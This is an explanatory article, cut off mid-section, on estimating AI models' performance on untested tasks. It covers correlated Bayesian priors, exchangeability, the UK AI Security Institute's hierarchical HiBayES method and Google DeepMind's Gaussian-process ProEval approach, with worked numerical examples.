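# Inferring AI performance on untested tasks from results on correlated tested tasks

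## How a result on one task becomes evidence about another

Most of what people want to know about an AI model lies outside the tasks it has been evaluated on. Even a benchmark (a fixed collection of test questions with a scoring rule) with many thousands of problems won't contain everything users ask for. Estimating the model's performance on those other tasks is a problem of statistical inference. One standard approach is Bayesian. An evaluator writes down expectations for many tasks at once, then uses the result on any one of them to update the expectations for the rest. The size of each update depends on how strongly performance on the two tasks is correlated.

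Suppose a developer has tested a new model on school mathematics problems in English and a few other languages, and the model has passed, but nobody has given it the same problems in Estonian. The results are some evidence about Estonian because the arithmetic is the same, so a model that can do it in English has at least part of what the Estonian problems require. They don't guarantee a pass, however. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) contains forecasts of this kind for languages left out of the data, and several large models scored well below the forecast on Estonian. A useful forecast therefore includes a margin of error, and the developer needs a basis for estimating that margin.

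### Tasks, variants and domains

A task is a kind of problem plus a way to score attempts at it. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, separates a task from its instances. Finding a path through a maze is a task, and each particular maze is an instance. A model may respond differently to the same instance on two tries, so Burden defines performance as the expected score, for example the share of attempts that reach the exit. A variant is a task made by changing another in a limited way, such as using new numbers, rewording it, or translating it from English into Estonian. A domain is a broad field of tasks, such as mathematics, cyber security or biology. The target task is the task a claim is about, which nobody has fully tested the model on.

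Evaluators cannot test every task, because tasks combine in arbitrary ways (Burden's example is solving an equation through poetry in Latin) and the number of samples needed for a fixed level of coverage grows exponentially with the number of ways in which instances can differ. Six features with ten settings each already make a million combinations. Burden therefore argues that an evaluator who declares a system fit for its purpose is making a prediction about future instances, whether or not the evaluator thinks of it that way. Common sense about difficulty is an unreliable basis for that prediction. Burden raises the case of a chess program that could defeat a world champion and lose to an amateur. Someone who had tested it only against champions would have wrongly expected it to beat the amateur.

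### Prior, correlation and posterior

A prior is a probability distribution describing what someone expects before a test, and the posterior is that distribution updated with the test result. Correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. Across many models' scores on two tasks, A and B, the correlation is near 1 if the models that beat the average on A also beat it on B by proportionate amounts. It is near 0 if a model's score on A doesn't help predict its score on B, and negative if models that do well on A tend to do poorly on B. A correlated prior is a single distribution over performance on both tasks that includes a correlation between them.

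For a Bayesian, a result on one task is evidence about another only if the two were considered dependent before the first was tested. Lockhart (2019) makes this point about measurements in general in *Bayes factors with (overly) informative priors*, using fleas as an example. He would struggle to guess a flea's mass, but after weighing one flea from a group he would know far more about the average mass of fleas in that group, because he already believed that fleas resemble each other.

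A prior that treats every task as independent of every other is a strong assumption, though it may look modest. Lockhart says that priors of this sort "deny learning". Suppose an evaluator considers 1,000 tasks and, for each, regards every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Because the separate uncertainties cancel in the average, the evaluator is about 95% sure before any test that the model's mean success rate is between 48% and 52%. If the model then fails completely on 900 of the tasks, the evaluator still expects a 50% success rate on each of the other 100.

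### The calculation for two tasks

The arithmetic is easier with log-odds than with success rates. A success rate $p$ has log-odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so 50% becomes 0, 73% becomes 1 and 88% becomes 2. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so a normal distribution can describe someone's expectations reasonably well.

Write $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ for the model's true performance on the two tasks, on this scale. The prior is a joint normal distribution with means $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$, and correlation $r$. The test on A has a finite number of questions, so it returns a noisy reading:

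$$y = \theta_A + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0, s^2).$$

The noise is independent of everything else. To find out what $y$ implies about B, split $\theta_B$ into a part that follows $y$ and a remainder:

$$\theta_B = \mu_B + b\,(y - \mu_A) + e.$$

Choose $b$ so that the remainder $e$ has no correlation with $y$. That requires $b$ to equal the covariance of $\theta_B$ and $y$ divided by the variance of $y$:

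$$b = \frac{r\,\sigma_A \sigma_B}{\sigma_A^2 + s^2}.$$

For jointly normal quantities, zero correlation means independence, so learning $y$ reveals nothing about $e$. The posterior for B is therefore normal, and its mean and variance are

$$\text{mean} = \mu_B + \frac{r\,\sigma_A \sigma_B}{\sigma_A^2 + s^2}\,(y - \mu_A), \qquad \text{variance} = \sigma_B^2\left(1 - r^2\,\frac{\sigma_A^2}{\sigma_A^2 + s^2}\right).$$

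When $s = 0$, this is a textbook result. *Conditional Distributions*, a page of Lancaster University course notes, derives it by the same kind of split.

In a numerical example, the test has no noise, both prior standard deviations are 1, and the evaluator expects 50% on both tasks beforehand. The model then scores 88% on A, a log-odds of 2.

| Correlation $r$ | Posterior mean for B (log-odds) | Standard deviation left for B | 95% range for the success rate on B |
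|---|---|---|---|
| before the test | 0 | 1.00 | 12% to 88% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.98 | 18% to 91% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.87 | 33% to 94% |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.44 | 72% to 93% |

A correlation of 0.5 moves the expectation halfway from the prior mean to the result on A, but the range still runs from 33% to 94%, which is too wide to be much use as a forecast. The range stays wide because a noise-free result removes a share $r^2$ of the variance. A correlation of 0.5 therefore removes a quarter of the variance, which lowers the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) by only 13%. Halving the standard deviation requires a correlation of about 0.87, and reducing it to a tenth requires 0.995.

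Noise in the score on A adds somewhat to the uncertainty about B. Fifty questions at a success rate of 88% give a standard error of roughly 0.44 on the log-odds scale. With $r = 0.9$, that noise raises the remaining standard deviation for B from 0.44 to about 0.57, and a longer test on A would remove most of the increase. With $r = 0.5$, it raises the standard deviation only from 0.87 to 0.89. In the second case, the developer could add ten thousand English questions and learn almost nothing more about Estonian. A few questions in Estonian, or in a language closer to it, would be more useful.

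The result $y$ appears in the formula for the mean but not the variance, so a very surprising score on A shifts the forecast for B a long way without changing its margin of error. A careful person would react differently, since a big surprise is some reason to doubt the assumptions. But the calculation treats $r$ as known, and if $r$ is wrong, the margin will be wrong without any sign of it.

### Where the correlation comes from

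Nothing in the test on A can supply $r$. Correlation describes how scores on A and B vary together across models, and one model contributes a single point to that picture; with only A tested, it doesn't contribute even that. A score of 88% on A fits equally well with a world in which strength on A goes with strength on B and with a world in which it goes with weakness. Repeating the test shrinks $s$ and leaves $r$ where it was. (One model's scores on many different tasks can show something related, namely whether tasks that resemble each other get similar scores from it. But that takes many tasks.)

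The most direct source of evidence about how two tasks are correlated is other models' results on them. The textbook *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) starts from a table with models as rows and test items as columns. Such a table gives $r$ for any two tasks on which enough models have results, and the evaluator then treats the new model as one more draw from the same population. *CogBattery* (2026) sets up a check on this step with 54 models from 23 families and one score for each of 13 tasks. It leaves out one whole family at a time, uses the other families to estimate how the tasks are related, and then predicts each of the missing family's scores from its scores on the remaining tasks. Leaving out whole families is the right precaution because models in the same family tend to be alike, so using a model's siblings to predict its scores would make the forecasts look more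 accurate than they would be for a model from a new family.

The condition that models come from "the same population" matters because $r$ can change a great deal depending on which models are included. Truong and Koyejo point out that human populations have a known structure, whereas the population of AI models consists of whichever models researchers chose to evaluate. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 in a collection that runs from tiny models to the largest ones, with standard deviations of 1 on both tasks. If we keep only the top models, whose scores on A have a standard deviation of 0.3, and the relation between the tasks is otherwise unchanged, the correlation drops to about 0.53. The typical error in predicting B from A is 0.44 in both collections, but the top models' scores on B have a standard deviation of only about 0.51, so the prediction hardly separates them. A correlation from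 a broad collection mostly reflects the fact that big models beat small ones, so an evaluator comparing two leading models needs evidence that can distinguish models of similar ability.

Missing results also limit which models a correlation can be based on. Truong and Koyejo's data for LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, cover 72 models and 1,055 problems, but only 88.8% of the model-problem pairs have results because evaluators ran older models on earlier, smaller sets of problems. Any correlation involving the newest problems is therefore based only on the newer, mostly stronger models.

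When there are few past results to compare, an evaluator can assume that tasks with similar descriptions will have correlated scores. The evaluator can measure this similarity with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A rule, called a kernel in Gaussian processes, then converts the similarity into an assumed correlation. Truong and Koyejo found this approach misleading for single questions. They compared the similarity of question embeddings with the correlation between models' right and wrong answers to the same questions. Even among pairs of questions with almost identical embeddings, the correlations ranged from −1 to +1, nearly at random.

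Some of that scatter may be measurement error, since a single question marked right or wrong carries little information and some questions have faulty answer keys. Truong and Koyejo describe a search of nine benchmarks for questions whose correlations looked wrong; human experts confirmed that up to 42 of the 50 most suspicious questions were invalid. Averages over a whole task should be more reliable. Still, the finding is a reason not to infer a correlation from wording.

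The remaining source of $r$ is judgment. An expert might judge that finding a flaw in a program and exploiting it take much the same skills, and so choose a high $r$. Statisticians have long preferred to use data where they can, and Gelman (2006) describes one attraction of hierarchical statistical models as their ability to estimate the parameters of a prior from data, so that an analyst doesn't have to specify them from subjective information. But this still requires results on several comparable tasks, and somebody has to decide which tasks are comparable.

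In practice, methods combine these sources of evidence. *Predicting Performance of Symbolic and Prompt Programs with Examples* (2026) concerns prompt programs, which are instructions that make a language model do a set job. Its method uses descriptions to find related tasks and prompt programs in a collection of earlier ones, and builds a prior, or starting expectation, from their records. It then runs the new program on a handful of examples and updates the prior on the passes and failures.

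### Tasks new to the model and tasks new to all models

The developer's model may be the only one without a score on the Estonian mathematics test. If forty other models have taken it, the evaluator can calculate the correlation between their Estonian and English scores and put that $r$ into the formula. When no model has results on a task, the evaluator has to assume the correlation or infer it from a description of the task.

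*Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) divides research on performance prediction in much the same way. Most earlier methods either fill in missing cells in a table of results, which requires some existing results on the task, or run a small part of a benchmark and extrapolate to the whole. The paper's task is instead to forecast a benchmark score from a written description of the data and test procedure, without running the model on the benchmark.

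Truong and Koyejo's figures give a rough idea of how much worse forecasts get when no other model's answers to a question are available. They report AUC, the chance that a forecast ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, with 0.5 for pure guessing. When they hide random cells of the table, so that other models' answers to each question stay visible, their statistical model typically reaches 0.92 to 0.97. When they hide whole questions and predict from the embeddings, it reaches 0.804. The two results come from different procedures, so the gap between them is only a rough indication. Some drop is to be expected, because the evaluator no longer knows how hard each question was for other models and must guess that from the text.

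*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* gives a more informative breakdown, covering 768 model-language pairs and forecasting scores from model size and language features. For each language in turn, the researchers removed all results in that language, refitted the statistical model on the rest and predicted the removed results. They predicted a language's average difficulty to within 3.2 percentage points, but the error for a particular model in that language was 5.98 points. Language features accounted for 92% of the variance between languages, but only 23% of the variance specific to particular pairings of model and language, such as a strong model's unexpected trouble with one language. Some errors were much larger than average. For example, Apertus-70B scored 23% on English, where its size and the features of English implied 75%.

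The forecast predicted fairly well how hard a new language would be for models in general, but not which model would do badly on it. A developer who wants to know whether a particular model is reliable in Estonian needs the second, less accurate kind of prediction. Even this was a favourable case, because the new task was a variant of a well-tested one, with results from many other languages to learn from. In a field where nobody has tested anything, an evaluator has no held-out results to check the forecast against and must use judgment to estimate the size of its error.

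### Exchangeable tasks

Evaluators with many tested tasks often assume that the tasks are exchangeable, so that they don't have to choose a separate correlation for every pair. Berestycki and Sejdinovic (2019), in lecture slides on Bayesian statistics, define exchangeability as a symmetry in the prior, meaning that the distribution stays the same when the labels are shuffled. Swapping the tasks' names would therefore not change the evaluator's expectations. The assumption is appropriate when no available information distinguishes one task from another.

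Tasks can differ a lot in difficulty and still be exchangeable to an evaluator who has not yet seen any results. Exchangeability requires only that the evaluator cannot say beforehand which tasks will have higher scores and which lower. "Exchangeable" is easily confused with "identical". According to the blog post *understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling a thanksgiving themed post* (2022), the statistician Oscar Kempthorne made this mistake in 1972, when he objected to an exchangeable prior for schools on the ground that schools differ widely.

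Under this assumption, it is simple to estimate performance on untested tasks from results on tested ones. Lockhart works out a case in which each tested item gets one attempt and the items' success rates come from a common distribution with an unknown average. If every value of that average is equally likely beforehand, the expected success rate on an untested item after $S$ successes on $n$ items is $(S+1)/(n+2)$. A model that succeeds on 18 of 20 items has an expected success rate of 19/22, or about 86%, on an untested one.

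That 86% is an expectation, and the task in question may lie far from it. The normal version of the calculation shows how far. If every pair of tasks has the same correlation $r$ and all prior standard deviations are 1, then $k$ noise-free results leave the next task with a variance of

$$1 - \frac{k r^2}{1 + (k-1)r}.$$

As $k$ grows, this variance falls towards $1 - r$. With $r = 0.5$, one result leaves a standard deviation of 0.87, ten leave 0.74, and more results can't bring it below 0.71. The remaining uncertainty is specific to the target task, and only a test on that task, or on one closer to it than the others are, can reduce it.

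Exchangeability fails when the labels carry information. *Choosing a hierarchical prior*, a set of teaching notes, gives the example of experiments run on two instruments, where anyone who suspects that the instrument affects the readings has to include that difference in the analysis. The same applies to twenty tested tasks in English and one untested task in Estonian. It also applies to twenty harmless tasks and one that the evaluator left out because it was dangerous, expensive or hard to score, since the reason for leaving it out distinguishes it from the rest. Truong and Koyejo similarly argue that an analyst who treats all benchmark items as exchangeable, when they come in groups, confuses variation within a benchmark with variation between benchmarks, and that the estimates may not generalise beyond the items tested.

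The usual solution is to make a weaker assumption. *The Concept of Exchangeability and its Applications* (Bernardo, 1996) describes partial exchangeability, which suits experiments that are related but not interchangeable and leads to hierarchical statistical models that combine their results. For example, the English problems can be treated as exchangeable with each other, and so can the Estonian ones, with a separate assumption linking the two groups. Exchangeability is easiest to defend within a narrow group. When a program generates a hundred variants of one template by changing names and numbers, hardly anyone could predict which ones the model will get wrong.

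## Variants within a task family: the UK AI Security Institute's hierarchical method

Even when an evaluator can treat the variants in a family as exchangeable, a forecast for the next variant depends on how much success rates differ between variants. Hierarchical models estimate that spread from the results. *Hierarchical Models*, a set of course notes, defines them as statistical models in which higher-level distributions govern lower-level parameters. In an evaluation, each variant has its own success rate, and a family-level distribution describes how those rates vary around their average.

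*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) sets out a framework of this kind from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. The framework is intended for small evaluations. A single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run, so an evaluator may have fewer than 20 results.

### Layers, regression and priors

Evaluation results come in layers. A model attempts the same question several times, questions belong to a benchmark, and benchmarks belong to a domain such as coding. Luettgau and colleagues call an analysis "flat" if it ignores these layers. For example, an analysis would be flat if an evaluator ran five variants of a task 100 times each and treated the results as 500 independent observations. The evaluator would overstate how much they know about the task family, because they have only five variants from which to estimate how variants differ.

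The framework starts with a regression on success counts. If variant $j$ gets $n_j$ attempts and the model succeeds on $y_j$ of them, a two-layer version is

$$y_j \sim \text{Binomial}(n_j, p_j), \qquad \log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j} = \theta_j, \qquad \theta_j \sim N(\mu, \tau^2).$$

Here $\mu$ is the family average in log-odds and $\tau$ is the standard deviation between variants. Further layers work the same way. To compare two models, Luettgau and colleagues give each model an average, each domain an offset from the model's average, and each benchmark an offset from its domain's average.

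Both $\mu$ and $\tau$ need priors. In the paper's first example, the prior for $\mu$ is centred on a success rate of 50% with a standard deviation of about 1.1 in log-odds. The prior for $\tau$ is a half-normal distribution (a normal distribution folded at zero) with a scale of 0.1, which puts 95% of the probability on spreads below 0.2. With a spread of 0.1 around an average of 50%, nearly all domains would have success rates between 45% and 55%.

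### Partial pooling

An evaluator could estimate each variant's success rate from its own results alone, or assume that all variants share one rate and combine their results. Partial pooling falls between these extremes, and $\tau$ determines how close it is to each.

Suppose $\mu$ and $\tau$ are known, and the test on variant $j$ gives observed log-odds $x_j$ with standard error $s_j$. The update works as it did for two tasks. Here the reading $x_j$ has variance $\tau^2 + s_j^2$ and covariance $\tau^2$ with $\theta_j$, so the posterior for $\theta_j$ has

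$$\text{mean} = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s_j^2}\,(x_j - \mu), \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{\tau^2 s_j^2}{\tau^2 + s_j^2}.$$

The fraction in the first formula is the weight on the variant's own result, and the family average gets the rest. For example, suppose the family average is 62% (log-odds 0.5) and the model succeeded in 16 of 20 runs (80%) on one variant. The standard error of that variant's log-odds is about 0.56.

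| Spread $\tau$ | Weight on the variant's own result | Estimate for the tested variant | 95% range, tested variant | 95% range, untested variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3% | 63% | 58% to 67% | 58% to 67% |
| 0.3 | 22% | 67% | 55% to 77% | 48% to 75% |
| 0.8 | 67% | 75% | 55% to 88% | 26% to 89% |
| 2.0 | 93% | 79% | 57% to 92% | 3% to 99% |

With a spread of 0.1, the 20 runs hardly affect the estimate. More runs would reduce $s_j$ and give the variant's own result more weight, so with enough runs a wrong value of $\tau$ would barely affect the estimate. An untested variant has no results of its own, so its range depends on $\tau$ no matter how many runs the other variants get.

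In practice the evaluator has to estimate $\mu$ as well. Given $\tau$, the best estimate is an average of the $x_j$ with weights proportional to $1/(\tau^2 + s_j^2)$. When every $s_j$ is small compared with $\tau$, the variants get almost equal weight, even if one had ten times as many runs as another.

The hierarchy is also a way of specifying a correlation. Two variants are correlated because they share the same uncertain $\mu$. If the prior for $\mu$ has standard deviation $\omega$, then

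$$r = \frac{\omega^2}{\omega^2 + \tau^2}.$$

With $\omega = 1.1$, a spread of 0.8 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.66, and a spread of 0.1 corresponds to one of about 0.99. The half-normal prior in the paper's first example therefore assumes that a model's performance in different domains is almost perfectly correlated.

Partial pooling can help with tasks that have little test data. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) simulates two models on three question-answering tasks, one of which has few questions. A conventional bootstrap interval for the difference between the models ran from −0.059 to 0.0097, which included zero even though the models differed. The hierarchical analysis reduced the noise from the small task. This is a single constructed example, but the true difference was known, which it never is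 for real models.

The amount of pooling may matter less for ranking models than for forecasting performance on a particular task. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) ranked 4,272 models across 56 subjects. Complete pooling, which gives a model the same ability in every subject, produced a ranking that correlated at 0.938 with the paper's own.

### Fitting and comparing statistical models

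The posterior has no simple formula, so HiBayES approximates it with Markov chain Monte Carlo. The software takes a random walk through possible parameter values and visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. By default it runs four walks, discards the first 2,000 steps of each, and keeps the next 2,000 to 4,000. The analyst then checks that the walks agree, that they contain enough effectively independent samples, and that there were few or no numerical failures.

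These checks can show only that the software calculated the posterior properly. To check whether the assumptions were sensible, Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating results from the priors before fitting, to see whether the priors imply plausible data.

They compare statistical models using the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC). It approximates how well each statistical model would predict a new observation, based on how closely the model fits the data, with a penalty for flexibility.

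### The paper's examples

The first example uses one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gave 1,257 answers on coding and 6,768 on reasoning. HiBayES estimated its success rate at 47% on coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% on reasoning (83% to 85%). A plain average would be about 78%, because most of the answers came from reasoning. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance is halfway between the two domains' success rates. This is sensible if both domains matter equally, but a user who mostly needs reasoning might prefer the plain average.

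Luettgau and colleagues compare conventional error bars of one standard error, which cover about 68%, with hierarchical intervals that cover 95%. The conventional bars are therefore much narrower, and it is misleading to conclude from this, as they do, that conventional error bars are overconfident. An ordinary 95% interval for the coding answers would run from 44% to 50%, almost the same as the hierarchical one, because there was so much data that pooling changed little.

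The second example adds GPT-4o and splits each domain into two benchmarks. On DS-1000, a coding benchmark with 1,000 questions, the intervals were 34% to 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 47% to 53% for GPT-4o. On BoolQ, a reasoning benchmark, they were 75% to 78% and 80% to 83%. Standard t-tests found the same differences.

If Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 37% on DS-1000 and 47% on coding overall, it must have scored roughly 85% on MBPP, the other coding benchmark. The narrow interval for coding in the first example, 44% to 49%, therefore contains neither benchmark's score. The interval is for the average over a particular mix of questions, so it would be a poor forecast for a third coding benchmark.

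The third example is closer to the expensive evaluations that motivated the method. It covers four models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI assistants at three levels of difficulty, with 10 runs per task and 11,650 observations in total. On most tasks a model either passed every run or failed every run. A plain binomial regression fits such data badly, so Luettgau and colleagues also fitted a beta-binomial version, which gives each task its own success probability and allows many of these probabilities to be near 0 or 1. A beta-binomial version that included reasoning effort (how much computation a model spends before answering) had the best WAIC.

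They take this as evidence that reasoning effort affects success. But the null version differed from the winning version in two ways. It left out reasoning effort, and it used a plain binomial. The effects estimated within the winning version are more direct evidence. More effort helped o3-mini at every difficulty level and helped o1 on all but the hard tasks.

None of these examples tests a forecast for a task that the researchers left out. WAIC approximates leaving out one observation, and on GAIA the same task would still have results from other models and other effort settings. The comparison therefore shows which statistical model better describes the tested tasks. Luettgau and colleagues list estimating correlations between related tasks as future work, such as whether a computer science exam predicts performance on hacking exercises better than a philosophy exam does. The UK AI Security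 Institute's *HiBayES* web page also describes this as a possible extension. Luettgau and colleagues' claim that hierarchical estimates generalise more reliably to real-world use may be right, but the paper does not test it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a later trial with human participants, used a similar comparison, leave-one-out cross-validation, to choose a statistical model that partially pooled results across five tasks. However, *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) found that a simple statistical model could win a leave-one-out comparison and still misestimate the system's true quality.

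### The family average and a new variant

Suppose an evaluator has tested five variants so thoroughly that the noise in each result is negligible. Their mean log-odds of success is 0.5, which corresponds to a success rate of 62%, and the standard deviation between variants is 0.8 in log-odds. The evaluator treats this spread as known and starts with no strong expectation about the family average.

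The average of five variants has a standard error of $0.8/\sqrt{5} = 0.36$. A 95% interval for the family average is therefore

$$0.5 \pm 1.96 \times 0.36 = (-0.20,\ 1.20),$$

or about 45% to 77%. A new variant differs from the family average by its own random amount, with standard deviation 0.8. The two sources of uncertainty are independent, so their variances add:

$$0.8\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{5}} = 0.88, \qquad 0.5 \pm 1.96 \times 0.88 = (-1.22,\ 2.22).$$

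That is about 23% to 90%. If each variant had 100 runs, a flat analysis of all 500 would give an interval of roughly 58% to 66%, which is too narrow for either claim.

If the developer requires a success rate of at least 50%, the family average has about an 8% chance of falling short, while a new variant has about a 28% chance. Testing 100 variants instead of five would narrow the interval for the average to about 59% to 66%, but the interval for a new variant would still run from 25% to 89%.

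### When the spread must be estimated

In practice, nobody knows the spread exactly. If the 0.8 is the standard deviation calculated from the five results, a 95% confidence interval for the true spread runs from about 0.5 to 2.3. The standard correction replaces the multiplier 1.96 with 2.78, from a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which widens the interval for the family average to 38% to 82% and the interval for a new variant to 13% to 95%.

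More runs of the same five variants can't fix this, because learning more about the spread requires more variants. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) describes the same limit for differences between AI systems: a variance estimated from $n$ systems has only $n-1$ degrees of freedom, even if the noise components have tens of thousands. The uncertainty can be large. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) used four benchmarks and four scaffolds (software that gives a model tools and turns its outputs into actions) to estimate how reliably such tests rank models. The estimate was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.88.

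With so few units, the prior for $\tau$ strongly affects the estimated spread. In the first HiBayES example, the two domains are 1.8 apart in log-odds, and their standard deviation is about 1.26. If we treat those two results as exact and apply the paper's half-normal prior, the most likely spread is only about 0.35. The 95% range for a third domain would then be roughly 47% to 83%, no wider than the gap between the two domains already tested. An exponential prior with a mean of 1 would put the most likely spread at about 0.9. The choice of prior has almost no effect on the published estimates for coding and reasoning, because thousands of answers determine those.

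The HiBayES software now offers exponential priors for cases where the half-normal ones are too informative, according to its documentation page *Statistical Models*. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) uses an exponential prior with a mean of 1 in a later method from the same institute for deciding when an evaluation has enough data. Even with this wider prior, 94% intervals for the group average contained the true value in only about 80% of simulated cases with moderate differences between items. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) avoids relying on one prior by combining partial pooling with imprecise probability, which gives bounds on an answer instead of a single distribution.

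### Is the untested variant like the tested ones?

All of these intervals assume that the new variant is exchangeable with the tested ones. Pilditch considers this reasonable when items come from a well-defined population and the model behaves consistently during the evaluation. The assumption fails if the factors that determined which variants were tested also affect how hard they are.

Researchers often choose variants because they are easy to construct and grade. *PerfCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark for writing fast programs, creates variants of its tasks by changing input size, data density, number of iterations or batch shape. The meaning of the task stays the same, and a fixed program checks each answer. This is a good way to get many comparable tasks, but a user might also change what the program has to do, or ask for something that no automatic check can grade. The spread in performance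 among the generated variants is a poor guide to the effect of such changes, which could well be larger.

Some researchers deliberately choose difficult variants. *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?* (2026) started with 58 questions that GPT-5.4 had answered correctly. A language model then proposed altered versions, and in one procedure it kept revising any that GPT-5.4 still answered correctly. Accuracy fell for every model tested. The original 58 questions would overstate GPT-5.4's ability because it had answered them all correctly, while the altered ones would understate its ability on ordinary variants. The Harbor Index, a set of 82 tasks for AI agents, has a similar problem. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, explain that its creators selected the tasks from more than 6,000 candidates, partly for difficulty. An agent's success rate on those 82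 tasks therefore shouldn't be used as a forecast of its success on a randomly chosen candidate.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats rewordings as exchangeable only if the task, inserted content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring all stay fixed. Even then, estimates of how much wording matters differ greatly. *Brittlebench* (2026) attributes over half of the variance on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, to small changes in the input, while *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) finds that prompt variation explains about 0.01% of the variance there after setting aside the other factors.

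Both findings could be right. The second is about whether some wordings are better on average, and that effect can be close to zero even if each rewording changes which questions a model gets right. One paper may also have reworded its questions more heavily than the other. In either case, an evaluator can't apply a spread measured for one kind of rewording to another.

The assumption can also fail when all the tested variants use the same scaffold and the target task uses a different one. Hardy and colleagues found that changing the scaffold could substantially reorder models on some benchmarks. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the ranking's reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153, because there were too few scaffolds. They also warn that partial pooling doesn't by itself correct for selective testing.

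If the untested variants in the five-variant example were harder by 1 unit of log-odds on average, a typical one would have a success rate of 38% instead of 62%. With the spread still 0.8, the interval from 23% to 90% would contain a new variant's success rate about 79% of the time instead of 95%. Predicting each tested variant's success rate from the other four wouldn't reveal the problem, because all five were selected the same way.

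An evaluator who knows what distinguishes the new variant can add that feature to the regression, as the GAIA example does with difficulty. When items differ systematically in difficulty, Pilditch suggests dividing them into more uniform groups, although each group then needs enough data of its own. Neither remedy helps with a kind of variant that nobody has tried.

The direct check is to build and grade a few of the awkward variants anyway. Under exchangeability, a new variant has a 1 in 6 chance of scoring below all five tested ones (ignoring ties), and this doesn't depend on normal distributions or the size of $\tau$. One such result is therefore weak evidence against exchangeability. Under the same assumption, the chance that two new variants both score below all five is 1 in 21, and for three it is 1 in 56.

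## From tested prompts to untested prompts: Google DeepMind's ProEval

The hierarchical method treats the variants in a family as exchangeable, so it gives every untested variant the same forecast. But an evaluator may know that some questions are more closely related than others. If models that fail one question about percentages also tend to fail a certain question about discounts, a failure on the first should raise the predicted chance of failure on the second more than on a question about train timetables. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, turns this idea into a method. The evaluator tests a model on a few prompts from a benchmark, forecasts its score on each of the others, and averages all the actual and forecast scores to estimate the failure rate.

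*Active Surrogate Estimators* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2022) had already proposed filling in missing results this way, by interpolating a model's errors on unlabelled inputs instead of averaging over a sample. ProEval adds a prior from evaluations of other models, so the evaluator starts with an estimate of which prompts are hard.

### A Gaussian process over prompts

Let $f(x)$ be the model's failure score on prompt $x$, which is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. A Gaussian process is a correlated prior over $f$ at every possible prompt, in which the scores on any finite set of prompts have a joint normal distribution. Two functions define it. The mean function $\mu(x)$ is the expected score on a prompt before any test. The kernel $k(x, x')$ is the covariance between the scores on two prompts, and $k(x, x)$ is the variance of the score on one. For a benchmark of 1,000 prompts,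 the kernel gives about half a million separate values, too many to choose by judgment.

Suppose the evaluator has tested the prompts $X = (x_1, \dots, x_t)$ and obtained scores $y$, each with noise variance $\sigma^2$. Let $K$ be the matrix of prior covariances among the tested prompts. The posterior is another Gaussian process, with

$$\mu_t(x) = \mu(x) + k(x, X)\,(K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\,(y - \mu(X)),$$

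$$k_t(x, x') = k(x, x') - k(x, X)\,(K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\,k(X, x').$$

This is the two-task calculation extended to many tested tasks. The term $y - \mu(X)$ contains the differences between actual and expected scores. The covariances $k(x, X)$ determine how much each difference affects the predicted score for prompt $x$. The inverse matrix corrects for overlap, so that two nearly identical tested prompts don't count as two independent pieces of evidence.

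With one tested prompt the matrix is a single number, and the update is easy to do by hand. Suppose two prompts each have an expected failure score of 0.4 and a variance of 0.04, their covariance is 0.03 (a correlation of 0.75), and the noise variance is 0.01. The model fails the first prompt, so $y = 1$. For the second prompt,

$$\text{mean} = 0.4 + \frac{0.03}{0.04 + 0.01}\,(1 - 0.4) = 0.76, \qquad \text{variance} = 0.04 - \frac{0.03^2}{0.04 + 0.01} = 0.022.$$

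The expected score rises from 0.4 to 0.76, and the standard deviation falls from 0.20 to 0.15. The first prompt's own expected score becomes 0.88 instead of 1 because the calculation treats a small part of the result as noise.

The 95% range for the second prompt runs from 0.47 to 1.05, which includes impossible failure scores above 1 because the normal distribution is only an approximation here. The variances in the example are also small for pass/fail results. If 40% of models fail a question, the variance of the score across models is 0.24. Multiplying all the variances and the covariance by six leaves the expected score at 0.76 but raises the remaining variance to 0.132, a standard deviation of 0.36. So the forecast for any single pass/fail prompt is very uncertain even at a high correlation.

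Huang and colleagues chose the normal approximation because it gives exact formulas that are quick to compute. They also tried a Gaussian process classifier, which is designed for yes/no outcomes but needs a further approximation to fit. With 1% of the prompts tested, its estimated failure rate was off by 16.5 percentage points on one benchmark and 5.2 on another. These errors were much larger than those of their main method.

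### The average and the choice of the next prompt

The quantity of interest is usually the average failure rate $S$ over all $M$ prompts. Its posterior mean and variance follow directly from the Gaussian process:

$$E[S] = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j} \mu_t(x_j), \qquad \text{Var}[S] = \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j} k_t(x_i, x_j).$$

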